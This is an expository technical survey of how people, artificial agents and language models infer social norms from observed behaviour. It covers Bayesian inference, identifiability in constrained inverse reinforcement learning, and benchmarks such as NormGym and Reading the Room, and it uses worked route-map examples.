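*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) uses similar rules in SocialBot, a program that lets people specify what it may reveal about them. SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, but the dialogues were synthetic and the researchers decided which answers were correct. In one dialogue, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot is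 expected to refuse, because a prohibition overrides a permission when the two overlap and neither includes the other. However, Plato might have meant juice as an exception.

If the travellers followed this rule, they would avoid b however late the detour made them. The rules also don't capture conflicts that arise only from circumstances. Joyce describes a shop worker who must answer the phone immediately and must also serve customers at the till. Neither norm forbids what the other requires, so they don't conflict under Olson and colleagues' definitions. A planner using an MDP would detect a conflict, because no policy satisfies both norms when the phone rings during a sale.

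People seem to care about recency, but also about the type of norm and their own values. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018), a study of 396 people, found that all three improved predictions of how users wanted to settle conflicts about sharing their location.

### Tests with people and language models

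Kasenberg and Scheutz used their own planning program as the demonstrator in their grid. Its priorities never changed, but people are less consistent. *ScenicRules* (2026) compares a ranking of driving rules, with safety-critical ones at the top, with people's judgements of which of two trajectories is better. The ranking disagreed with people about 20% of the time, but even the typical annotator agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time.

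Rankings made for particular scenarios matched people's judgements better than a single ranking for all of them. This is a problem for any learner that assumes a fixed order or fixed weights, because a choice in one setting may not predict the choice in another. Philosophers have a similar view of duties. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) discusses W. D. Ross's example of someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise, and recommends weighing the two duties in context.

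Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, asked 210 people to interpret ambiguous requests to a robot, such as "hand me the book". In each scene, a norm was supposed to determine which object the speaker meant. When the norm was to serve with clean items, 59% of answers named only the expected object. This fell to 37% when the robot was tidying and had to prioritize hazards over dirty items, and to 31% in a library where it had to prioritize dirty items on the floor over books. These figures may overstate agreement, because Abrams and colleagues kept only questions where the expected object received or tied for the most votes.

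They also tested twelve language models from 2024 and 2025 on 9,000 scenes based on these questions. The models chose the expected object about 44% of the time, and about 71% when they also received a list of the norms. GPT-4.1 improved from 60% to 99.6%. The list apparently included the two priority rules, so the improvement shows that a model can apply a stated priority but doesn't show that it can infer one from behaviour.

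There is some evidence that a single set of priorities can explain how a language model settles different conflicts. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, gave each value, such as honesty or helpfulness, its own set of coefficients on a model's internal activations. They used the difference between two values' coefficients to predict which value would win. For pairs of values with no labelled examples, 69% to 81% of comparisons correctly ranked a case where the first value won above a case where it lost, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were less accurate for conflicts between two protective values.

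The priorities that a language model expresses depend partly on how researchers ask about them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' answers to a questionnaire about abstract values with their answers in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models generally gave less weight to abstract values and more to personal and practical ones, such as the welfare of people close by. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites a study in which priorities also shifted between multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers. A learner that infers a model's priorities from how it ranks its norms when asked may therefore get a different order from one that infers them from what the model does when those norms conflict.

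## Telling a norm from a private aim or a common habit

Obeying a norm can look exactly like following a personal preference. Suppose that "never b" holds on the map with three routes and that the compliance rate is 70%. The travellers who take the norm into account split evenly between c and e, so 35% of all travellers take each of those routes. The other 30% choose at random, which adds 10% to each of the three routes. In total, 10% go through b and 45% through each of c and e.

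Now suppose there is no norm and travellers merely dislike b. In Scobee and Sastry's model of choice, with β at 1, a dislike worth 1.5 units of reward produces the same percentages. A habit could also produce them, if 70% of travellers keep to c or e because somebody once showed them that way and the rest choose at random. Any given journey has the same probability under all three explanations, so observing more journeys cannot favour one explanation over the others.

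Tracking individual travellers doesn't help. The learner might find that 70% of people never enter b and the other 30% go there on a third of their trips. That would fit a norm that some people ignore, but also a population in which 70% of people can't stand b and the rest don't mind it.

### Where the explanations differ

To tell the explanations apart, a learner needs situations in which they predict different behaviour.

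| Explanation | Travellers with other aims arrive | b becomes much the best route | Somebody goes through b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | They avoid b too, once they know the norm | Most people still avoid b | Others object |
| Private dislike | Only some avoid b | People with a mild dislike switch to b | Nobody minds |
| Common habit | They avoid b if they have picked up the habit | People switch to b once they notice | Surprise at most |

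Several people avoiding the same thing is stronger evidence of a norm than one person avoiding it repeatedly. Suppose one road in a hundred is banned, everyone obeys the bans, and one traveller in five dislikes road b enough to stay off it. If a traveller with good reason to take road b avoids it, the probability that it is banned rises from 1% to about 5%. Seeing the same traveller avoid it again adds nothing, because someone who dislikes the road that much would always avoid it. If five different travellers with good reason to take the road avoid it, the probability rises to 97%.

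This calculation assumes that people's dislikes are independent, but people with similar errands often dislike the same things. Agreement among travellers with different aims is therefore better evidence of a norm than agreement among five commuters. If a farmer with a cart and a runner out for exercise both go round b, it is harder to think of a drawback that would matter to both. Their agreement does less to rule out a common habit, because neighbours can pick up habits from one another whatever their errands.

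A norm can be distinguished from a mild dislike by whether people keep avoiding b when the alternatives get much worse. Suppose that roadworks make the other two routes worse by 4 units of reward. If travellers merely disliked b by 1.5 units, 86% would now go through it, compared with only 29% if 70% of travellers still obeyed a norm against it. This test can fail when the dislike is strong or the norm is weak. For example, if breaking the norm troubled people by only 1.5 units, they would go through b just as often as people who disliked it by that amount.

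How people react to others' behavior is the most direct evidence of a norm, because someone who merely dislikes a place has no reason to object when others go there. However, sanctions can be rare and misleading.

### How people judge

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports an experiment on how people infer norms. The hypothesis was that people think of norms as shared by everyone in a setting and of desires as belonging to individuals. The researchers recruited 200 Americans online and gave each two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy looks on.

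For each story, one group of participants estimated the probabilities needed for the inference, such as how likely it is that a norm about trays exists, that Bailey wants to return the tray, and that somebody with or without that desire would return it if the norm existed. Another group estimated how likely the norm and the desires were, given various actions. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to combine the first group's estimates and compared the results with the second group's estimates.

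Such a model separates norms from desires by treating an act as weaker evidence of a norm when a known desire partly explains it. Suppose that a norm of returning trays and Bailey's desire to return the tray are independent and each 50% likely. Suppose also that people return trays 90% of the time when they have both reasons, 60% when they have one and 10% when they have neither. If Bailey returns the tray, the probability of the norm rises from 50% to 68%. It rises to 86% if the observer also knows that Bailey hates carrying trays, but only to 60% if the observer knows that Bailey enjoys it.

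The researchers tested three models that included both norms and desires. In one, norms and desires are independent and both affect actions. In another, norms affect actions only by changing what people want. In the third, norms affect both desires and actions. All three predicted participants' conclusions well, and better than models that left out either norms or desires. Participants thought the norm less likely when Bailey left the tray, and more likely again when Casey objected, so they combined evidence from two people in different roles.

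It is less clear which of the three models people use. Participants thought that a norm makes people more likely to want to comply, and also more likely to comply regardless of what they want. Both answers support the third model, which also best predicted the conclusions about litter, but the other two models better predicted the conclusions about the trays.

If the third model is right, a norm and a preference can both explain why a traveller avoids b. A person who has absorbed a norm against b may come to dislike going there, so asking travellers whether they like b would not settle whether they are following a norm.

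The stories also made the task easy, because the norms were familiar. Many participants were certain that the norm existed before reading about anyone's behaviour, and the paper recommends using a less familiar setting. Each story had only one person who could comply and one who could object, so the experiment did not test whether participants draw stronger conclusions when several people with different aims behave alike.

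### Shared rules added to private rewards

Artificial agents can make the same division. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan give each agent i its own reward Rᵢ and subtract the expected cost of breaking norms:

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − Σₙ Pᵢ(n) · Cᵢ(n) · vₙ

Here Pᵢ(n) is the probability that the agent assigns to norm n, Cᵢ(n) is how much breaking n would trouble it, and vₙ is 1 if its behaviour breaks n and 0 otherwise. For a single agent who is sure of the norm, the trouble of breaking it works exactly like a dislike. The difference between a norm and a dislike is the assumption that the same norms apply to everybody.

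The agents live in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when more apples are around them, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Each agent has its own territory, and its appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The learner considers 68 candidate norms. A prohibition rules out actions with a certain effect, such as stepping onto apples in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

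After each action a that it observes in a state s, the learner updates every candidate separately:

new P(n) ∝ π(a | s, n) · P(n), with π(a | s, n) ∝ exp(Qₙ(s, a))

Qₙ(s, a) is the value of the action to an agent that wants apples and knows that n is in force. If taking an apple is worth one unit more than walking past it, an agent under no ban would take it 73% of the time. Each time somebody walks past, the odds of a ban that would certainly have stopped them, compared with no ban, rise by a factor of 3.7. As in constraint inference, the learner relies on behaviour that seems to go against self-interest, so it has to know what agents want.

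In the experiments, every agent gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple, and the learner does not estimate individual tastes, so an agent that disliked apples would look like one obeying a norm. The formula also gives ten refusals by one agent the same weight as one refusal by each of ten agents, although only the second pattern is good evidence that a rule is shared. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assume that norms are shared so that the learner can learn them quickly, but they do not test this assumption against private preference.

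In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who were certain of five norms. Over 13 runs, it learned most of the norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that other learners need, though the newcomer, unlike those learners, started with a list of candidate norms and a model of the world. At the end, the newcomer gave the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

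False norms were a bigger problem. With five norms in force, the newcomer had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real, or roughly four out of 13. This precision had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so further observation added false norms faster than true ones. With only one norm in force, precision was 6%.

Some of the false norms were side effects of the real ones. For instance, newcomers learned that nobody may move while more than 55% of the river is dirty. Cleaners kept the river cleaner than that, so nobody was ever seen moving in those conditions. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. A duty to clean at 40% dirt resembles the real duty to clean at 30%, and a learner that evaluates each candidate as if it were the only norm cannot detect that one of them already explains the behaviour.

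### Norms that outlive their followers, and norms that begin as mistakes

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan next gave the agents limited lifespans. They started with six agents, two in each role, and three of the six knew the norms. The agents died at different times, and a newcomer that knew no norms replaced each one. A ban on eating too many apples survived three generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it from all the other agents.

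Obligations tended to die out, even with lifespans of 600 steps. A new cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. Every ten steps, the agents also chose again which norms to follow, with a probability for each norm that depended on how strongly they believed in it. An agent could abandon a duty halfway through, so the others had less evidence that the duty existed. Eventually, even the agents that had started with the obligations forgot them.

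The same process can also create norms. In the last experiment, three agents started without any established norms and gave each candidate norm a low probability of being in force. Occasionally, one of them followed a candidate in case it was in force. The others saw behaviour that fitted the norm, raised their estimates and followed it more often themselves, which raised the first agent's estimate. After 300 steps, the agents had agreed on several norms that nobody had introduced. Many of these norms served no purpose, like the one about blue berries in Vinitsky and colleagues' game, but they emerged without punishment.

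It is doubtful that these are norms by Malle and colleagues' definition. The agents follow them because breaking a supposed norm lowers their own reward, and no agent demands that others comply. They could equally be described as habits that everyone mistakes for norms. A newcomer could not detect the mistake by watching, and would help to keep it going.

### A café with arbitrary rules

Language models seem well placed to learn norms, since they already know a great deal about how people behave. To find out whether they can learn a norm they have never met, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed them in simulated communities with 50 invented norms. These fall into four families:

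- Access norms (12) limit where people may go, as in "leave only by the left door".
- Procedure norms (11) govern how or when one person may act, as in "move only on even-numbered turns".
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag that starts to the right.
- Allocation norms (11) divide up shared resources, for example by assigning each social group its own seats.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in a café with other agents, who have their own errands. At least one of them ignores the norm. Whenever anybody breaks it, a red cross marks the offender for one step. At every step, the model chooses the newcomer's action and writes a description of the norm. Its final description then stays fixed for six tests. Three take place in the same café with new starting positions and goals, and three on a layout the model has not seen, such as a bank or a library. In every test,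 the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without violating the norm.

| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout / new layout | Goals reached, same layout / new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% / 51.3% | 95.7% / 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% / 40.7% | 86.3% / 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% / 16.7% | 90.3% / 87.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% / 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% / 3.0–50.0% |
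| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% / 88.7% | 99.7% / 97.0% |
| People, best performance on each norm | 88.0% / 88.0% | 100% / 100% |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show that its joint success more than doubles when it knows the norm, so most of its failures come from not finding the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The models apply what they learn to new layouts fairly well.

The human figure is much less informative. Fifty people attempted two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best performance on each. If each person had a 40% chance of success with a norm, the best of four would succeed 87% of the time. The average participant may therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5. The figure can show only that the tasks are solvable, which Li and colleagues say is what they included people to check.

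### Learning from one's own mistakes

To see what the models learned from, Li and colleagues had another language model score each written description against the true norm. The stronger models' descriptions improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then barely changed, although the models kept breaking the norm. The descriptions improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

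In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol maintained that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a red cross. Every violation in this world produces a cross at once, so a single unmarked move was enough to refute the rule. The model revised its description only when it received a cross itself.

Part of the gap may be due to how the models receive the evidence. A newcomer's prompt and memory both record its own sanctions in words, but sanctions on others apparently appear mainly as marks in a picture. A model that reads text better than pictures would learn more from its own violations for that reason alone. Describing everyone's sanctions in words would show how much of the gap remains.

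Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge others' actions worked best, raising its joint success from 0% to 13.7%. Its descriptions still hardly changed after it watched other agents.

The models also inferred rules that did not exist, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomers did. Claude Opus 5's final descriptions often contained four or more rules. Of these, 43% were spurious and another 29% only restated the task. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. A newcomer that obeys three unnecessary rules still counts as a joint success if it reaches its goals, so the model with the best score could also have inferred many false rules.

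### Copying the quirks with the norm

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model would mistake a common habit for a norm. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as always using the same exit or pausing after every move. Nobody was marked for not following the habit. The model kept its perfect score on six norms and never named the habit as the norm. On one of the other two, it thought the pauses were a sign of rules about queuing and right of way, and didn't notice that a door was forbidden.

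This is encouraging, but the test began with norms that were already easy for the model. The score also counts only violations of the true norm, so a newcomer that copied everybody's exit as well would usually still pass.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, measured copying directly, with less encouraging results. Their newcomer is a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, which has to answer difficult exam questions. Two better-informed models will discuss each question with it if its messages follow a norm that nobody has explained. Otherwise, they reply "No response." In each run of 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often later.

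The 48 norms are arbitrary rules about text. Some require a lightning-bolt emoji or exactly three paragraphs, and others replace a common word with an invented one, such as "drendal" for "and". The newcomer's reward for learning the norm is greater accuracy when the others share their reasoning.

A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates largely failed to learn the norms, even when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, took its place. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a separate module that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. They compared four designs:

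- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble transcripts of the other agents, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit writes down a rule that would explain the transcripts and then applies it.
- Contrastive also looks at messages that met with a refusal, and searches for what they lacked.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each agent believes the norm to be and whether that agent is enforcing it.

Direct Edit did best, with messages that followed the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit's rate depended heavily on the model inside the module, at 6% with Qwen3 8B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 63% with Gemma 4 31B. Across all designs, norms that only required inserting something, such as a symbol or a phrase, were the easiest, at 61%, while those that required an exact count were much harder, at 17%. Direct Edit never has to identify the norm, so its success shows how far imitation can go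 in this setting.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents their own quirks that nobody enforced, such as adding stars or repeatedly using the word "side". The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks, and many copied the quirks more often than they followed the norm. One module correctly inferred that messages needed a lightning bolt, but its description of the norm also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. The two designs that take sanctions into account copied quirks somewhat less.

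A newcomer could separate the norm from the quirks by experiment. If its messages contain four features and always get replies, it can send four more, each leaving out a different feature, and see which omission brings a refusal. A newcomer that always copies everything never gets this evidence, because it never breaks the norm or leaves out an unnecessary feature. Wynn and colleagues likewise call for systems that check whether a message would have been refused without a given feature.

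### Over-imitation in children

Children commonly copy actions that a task does not require, which psychologists call over-imitation. If an adult taps a box before opening it, a child may tap the box too. According to the research that Wynn and colleagues cite, children often do this because they take the pointless action to be a norm. However, a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and co-workers found that preschool children copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying used up materials.

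Copying an unnecessary star may be equally sensible for a language model. A star takes almost no effort to add, while a model that breaks the real norm gets no help with the question. Even a newcomer that thought there was only a 5% chance that stars were required should include one.

Wynn and colleagues therefore limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or dividing the reasoning into at least twelve numbered steps, so that copying the quirks would leave less room for anything else. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. A selective learner should have dropped the quirks and kept the norm, but both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly all cases. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half under every design.

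Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying and reached the word limit. Scores fell most for the models that had copied most in the earlier test, which supports this conclusion. But a sonnet at the start of every message could also make the norm harder to notice, and a newcomer that missed the norm would lose the discussion and answer worse, even if it copied nothing. Running the same test without the word limit would separate the two explanations, since scores would recover only if copying had caused the fall.

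The comparison with children is also loose. The children saw a few physical actions and could see the downside of each, whereas the models had to find a symbol in long passages of text. The comparison still suggests a good test for any norm learner, which is to add a downside to an unenforced habit and see whether the learner drops it.

### Why the rules are silly

Both sets of researchers chose norms with no evident purpose, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-workers named "silly rules". One reason is experimental control. A language model may have learned from its training data to join the end of a queue, but it can't have learned from that data that customers at this particular café queue in a zigzag, so if it complies, it must have inferred the norm from what it saw.

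Silly rules are also common outside the laboratory. People enforce dress codes and forms of greeting as seriously as many rules that prevent harm. Such rules help keep a system of norms stable, according to work cited by Wynn and colleagues. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add that they may be valuable for what members learn from them. A community that still enforces the right greeting probably still enforces its other rules too.

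It is unclear how far the results apply to norms with a visible purpose, which should make their content easier to guess. Somebody who sees people walking round a wet floor can work out the likely rule and where else it applies. The scores in NormGym may therefore underestimate how well the same models would learn ordinary norms.

But a purpose makes it harder to tell whether a norm exists. People would walk round a wet floor for their own reasons, so avoiding it is ambiguous evidence of a norm, whereas hardly anybody would move only on even-numbered turns without a rule. Both tests also tell the models to look for a hidden norm, so they measure whether a model can identify the norm but not whether it can tell that there is one. A direct comparison would use the same café twice, with the forbidden area wet in one version and dry in the other, and would include runs in which nothing is forbidden.

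## What behaviour can and cannot identify

More observation would correct some of the mistakes in the previous sections but not others. A newcomer who has seen only trips through c may believe that everyone must go through c, and a few trips through e will correct this. But if the norm is "never b" and the newcomer believes "never go directly from a to b", no journey on the three-route map will correct the belief. It therefore helps to separate what unlimited evidence could settle from how much evidence a learner needs to settle it.

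### Norms that no journey can separate

A norm affects what a learner sees only through what people do and how others react. Suppose that two norms, n₁ and n₂, would produce the same behaviour and the same sanctions in every setting the learner observes. Any set of observations D is then equally probable under both. By Bayes' rule,

P(n₁ | D) / P(n₂ | D) = [P(D | n₁) / P(D | n₂)] × [P(n₁) / P(n₂)]

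The first factor on the right is 1, so the odds between the two norms do not change. A learner can still prefer n₁ because it is shorter, or because most norms the learner has encountered were of that kind, but these are prior assumptions that no observation supports.

On Cranefield and colleagues' graph with two routes, the norms "from a, do not go straight to b" and "from a, go straight to c" both permit only the route through c, so an observer can't tell from compliant journeys which norm applies. A traveller who goes to b breaks both norms at the same step, so the observer can't tell from bystanders' shouts either.

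A third route, through e, lets the learner distinguish the ban on going to b from the order to go to c, which shouts could not do. If 99% of travellers take the norm into account, a trip through e has a probability of 0.498 under the ban and 0.0033 under the order, so one such trip favours the ban by about 150 to 1. A trip through c favours the order, but only by 2 to 1. If the ban is in force, about half the travellers will go through e, so the learner will soon identify it.

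Ties of this kind seem to be common in worlds that restrict what can happen. Roy and Huang call two formulas equivalent relative to an environment if no trajectory possible there satisfies one and breaks the other. In a simulated taxi, for example, "eventually deliver the passenger" is equivalent to "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them", because the taxi can't deliver anyone it hasn't picked up. When their learner could construct any sequence of events, it came across 12 to 20 candidates per run that were equivalent to its current hypothesis, compared with about 300 when it could use only feasible sequences. It ended with the target formula in only 30 of the 80 runs with feasible sequences, and with an equivalent one in the other 50.

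### What a constraint hides

Researchers have worked out in more detail what behaviour reveals about rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which rewards could explain an agent that also obeys constraints. Their main results rest on these assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the learner knows the transition probabilities.
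- Each constraint caps the expected discounted total of some cost. The learner knows the costs and the caps, and the constraints leave the agent some room.
- The demonstrator behaves optimally, but its objective includes a regulariser, a term that usually favours varied behaviour.
- The learner knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, as it would after unlimited observation.

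If there are no constraints and the regulariser is entropy (a measure of how varied the choices are), the learner can recover the reward up to potential shaping. Shaping adds η(s) − γE[η(s′)] to the reward for each state and action, where η is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory, these terms cancel in expectation, except for one that depends only on the starting state, so they never change which behaviour is best.

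Constraints hide more than this if they are active, meaning the demonstrator goes right up to the limit. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, an agent chooses between two actions, the second worth 2 units more than the first. The agent would choose the second action 88% of the time, but a constraint caps it at 75%, so the agent chooses it exactly 75% of the time. Any advantage of 1.10 units or more would produce the same 75%, so even unlimited observation cannot show that the true advantage is 2.

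The learner in this example knows the constraint, but a newcomer who knows neither the constraint nor the reward faces a further ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with a strictly convex regulariser such as entropy, a constrained agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward includes a suitable penalty. In the example, a penalty of 0.90 on the second action has the same effect as the limit. The observed 75% therefore fits both an agent that likes the action a lot but respects a limit and an agent that likes it moderately and knows of no limit. Their behaviour would differ only if somebody lifted the limit, in which case the first would choose the action 88% of the time and the second would stay at 75%.

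Entropy also makes the learner's task easier than it would be with most people. An agent with this regulariser tries every open option now and then, and the learner can infer from the frequencies how much the agent values each. In another example, an unconstrained agent has a regulariser based on squared frequencies. It always chooses the better action, and would do so for any advantage of at least 1. If an agent never takes an option, the learner can tell only that the option is bad enough to avoid. Similarly, if a community always obeys "never b", the learner can't tell how strong the norm is.

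These ties are harmless until the world changes. Suppose a learner infers a reward that matches the true one, except that it adds one point when travellers set out towards c and subtracts 1.11 points when they leave c. With γ at 0.9 the two cancel, so both rewards predict the same journeys on the original map. But if a bypass makes the road towards c lead straight to d, travellers gain the point without the later deduction, and the learner will overestimate how many of them take that road.

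Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this problem is general. A learned reward gives the right behaviour under every small change to the transition probabilities and every possible cap only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. When there is more than one state, a learner that allows any reward can't identify the true reward this precisely from one environment. It can if it considers only rewards built from known features and no combination of those features imitates shaping or the constraint costs. A designer can check this condition when the transition probabilities are known. But the choice of features is an assumption, so the designer has resolved the tie with a prior rather than evidence.

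### Aims, errors and compliance

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns aims into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a way of behaving. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's behaviour perfectly and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

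Behaviour alone cannot identify an agent's reward, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and co-workers about regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. If a learner makes no further assumptions, then whatever it does, some possible reward would give it at least half the largest possible regret.

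One would expect the more absurd explanations to be complicated, so that a preference for simple ones would remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation, and show that three degenerate explanations are easy to build from the behaviour itself:

- The person wants nothing, and a planner that ignores rewards produces the behaviour.
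- The person gets a reward for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily collects it.
- The person is penalised for whatever they in fact do, and greedily seeks penalties.

A sensible explanation has to describe actual human biases, so it will probably be longer than these. It also has a twin of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans in exactly the opposite way. (Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some contrived languages would favour the sensible explanation. Their claims are about "reasonable" languages, which nobody has managed to define.)

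The same argument applies to norms, with the compliance rate in place of the planner. On the map with three routes, "never b" with 70% compliance sends 45% of travellers through c, 45% through e and 10% through b. The percentages would be the same if the norm were "go through b" and 70% of travellers deliberately defied it, choosing evenly between c and e, while the other 30% chose at random. Sanctions distinguish the two norms only if the learner assumes that a shout expresses disapproval. If bystanders in the second case shout at people who comply, the shouts in b also fit "go through b".

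The natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that nobody would take the second explanation seriously. People make mistakes, but they seldom pursue the reverse of what they want, and fairly weak assumptions about error may rule out most of the absurd explanations. This reply is compatible with their conclusion that a learner needs some such "normative assumptions" and cannot get them from observation. They also point out that people often agree on who is being irrational, which suggests that people share these assumptions.

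Not every assumption about the demonstrator rules out the opposite reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, study demonstrators whose shortfall from the best possible reward lies in a known range. The learner keeps every reward for which the observed behaviour falls short by an amount in that range. If the learner doesn't know the reward's scale, a scaled-down version of the opposite reward always fits, because an agent that does the reverse of what it wants loses very little if it hardly cares about the outcome.

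A better assumption is that people comply with a norm more often than they would by chance. "Never b" passes this test, since 90% of travellers avoid b and only 67% would by chance. "Go through b" fails, since only 10% go through b and 33% would by chance. However, "go through c" also passes, since 45% go through c and 33% would by chance. To reject it, the learner needs to assume something about how errors are distributed. If travellers who ignore the norm choose at random, "go through c" predicts equal traffic through b and e, but e gets four and a half times as much traffic as b.

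The learner may not know how travellers would choose without a norm. If b would attract a share q of them, and a fraction p complies with "never b", then (1 − p)q of them go through b. An observed share of 10% fits many combinations:

| Share that would take b without a norm | Compliance rate that gives 10% through b |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% (no sign of a norm) |
| 20% | 50% |
| 33% | 70% |
| 50% | 80% |

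A learner cannot tell which row is correct, however many journeys it observes. But if it is confident that at least a fifth of travellers would otherwise take the road, it can conclude that at least half of those travellers are avoiding it for some reason. That reason might still be a shared dislike. The exact compliance rate stays unknown, though a newcomer who only wants to know whether to go through b may not need it.

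### How many journeys it takes

For norms that predict different behaviour, the learner needs to know how long to watch. Cranefield and colleagues start with odds of 1 to 2 on each norm against "no norm". Suppose the learner acts on a norm once the odds reach 20 to 1, a 40-fold increase. The figures below apply their formula for routes and leave out sanctions.

With three routes and 99% compliance, each trip that avoids b multiplies the odds of "never b" by 1.495. Ten such trips are enough, since 1.495¹⁰ is about 56 and 1.495⁹ is only 37. With ten routes, one of them forbidden, a trip that avoids the forbidden route multiplies the odds by only 1.11, because nine travellers in ten would have avoided it anyway. The learner then needs 36 trips. It needs only six with two routes and about 370 with a hundred. The number of trips needed depends mostly on how likely travellers would be to take the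 forbidden route if it were open.

Imperfect compliance slows the learner down because violations count against the norm. At 70% compliance with three routes, a trip that avoids b multiplies the odds by 1.35 and a trip through b multiplies them by 0.3. Nine trips in ten avoid b, so the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.9 × ln 1.35 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.15

per trip. An increase of ln 40, or 3.69, therefore takes about 25 trips. A lucky learner that sees no violations needs 13.

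A sceptical prior requires less extra evidence than one might expect, because each observation multiplies the odds. In the case with three routes and 99% compliance, a learner who starts at odds of 1 to 99 needs 19 trips instead of 10.

Thirty-six trips are too few for a learner that considers every road equally likely to be banned. If ten roads are open and there is no norm, the chance that 36 random travellers all avoid one particular road is 2.3%, but the chance that they leave at least one of the ten unused is about 21%. The learner would therefore infer a ban that doesn't exist in about one such community in five. It can correct for this by dividing its prior among the ten possible bans, giving each odds of 1 to 20. It then needs 58 trips, and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2%.

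### When the assumed compliance rate is wrong

Cranefield and colleagues' formula requires a value for the compliance rate, and a learner that uses the wrong value can grow steadily more confident in a false conclusion. The table shows the average number of trips the learner needs to reach odds of 20 to 1 when "never b" is in force on the three-route map.

| True compliance rate | Rate the learner assumes | Trips needed |
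|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 10 |
| 99% | 70% | 13 |
| 70% | 70% | 25 |
| 70% | 99% | Never |

In the last row, one trip in ten goes through b. Each of those trips cuts the odds to a hundredth of their previous value, so the odds shrink by about 9% per trip on average. After 100 trips they are typically about 1 to 38,000, and further observation makes the error worse. The same happens whenever the learner assumes a rate of 99% and the true rate is below about 76%.

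Assuming a low compliance rate makes unpopular roads look forbidden, although a learner that assumes 70% when the truth is 99% needs only three more trips. At an assumed rate of 70%, the odds of a ban rise if fewer than about 20% of travellers use the road, whereas at 99% the threshold is about 8%. A muddy road that attracts 15% of travellers without any norm would therefore mislead a learner that assumes 70% but not one that assumes 99%.

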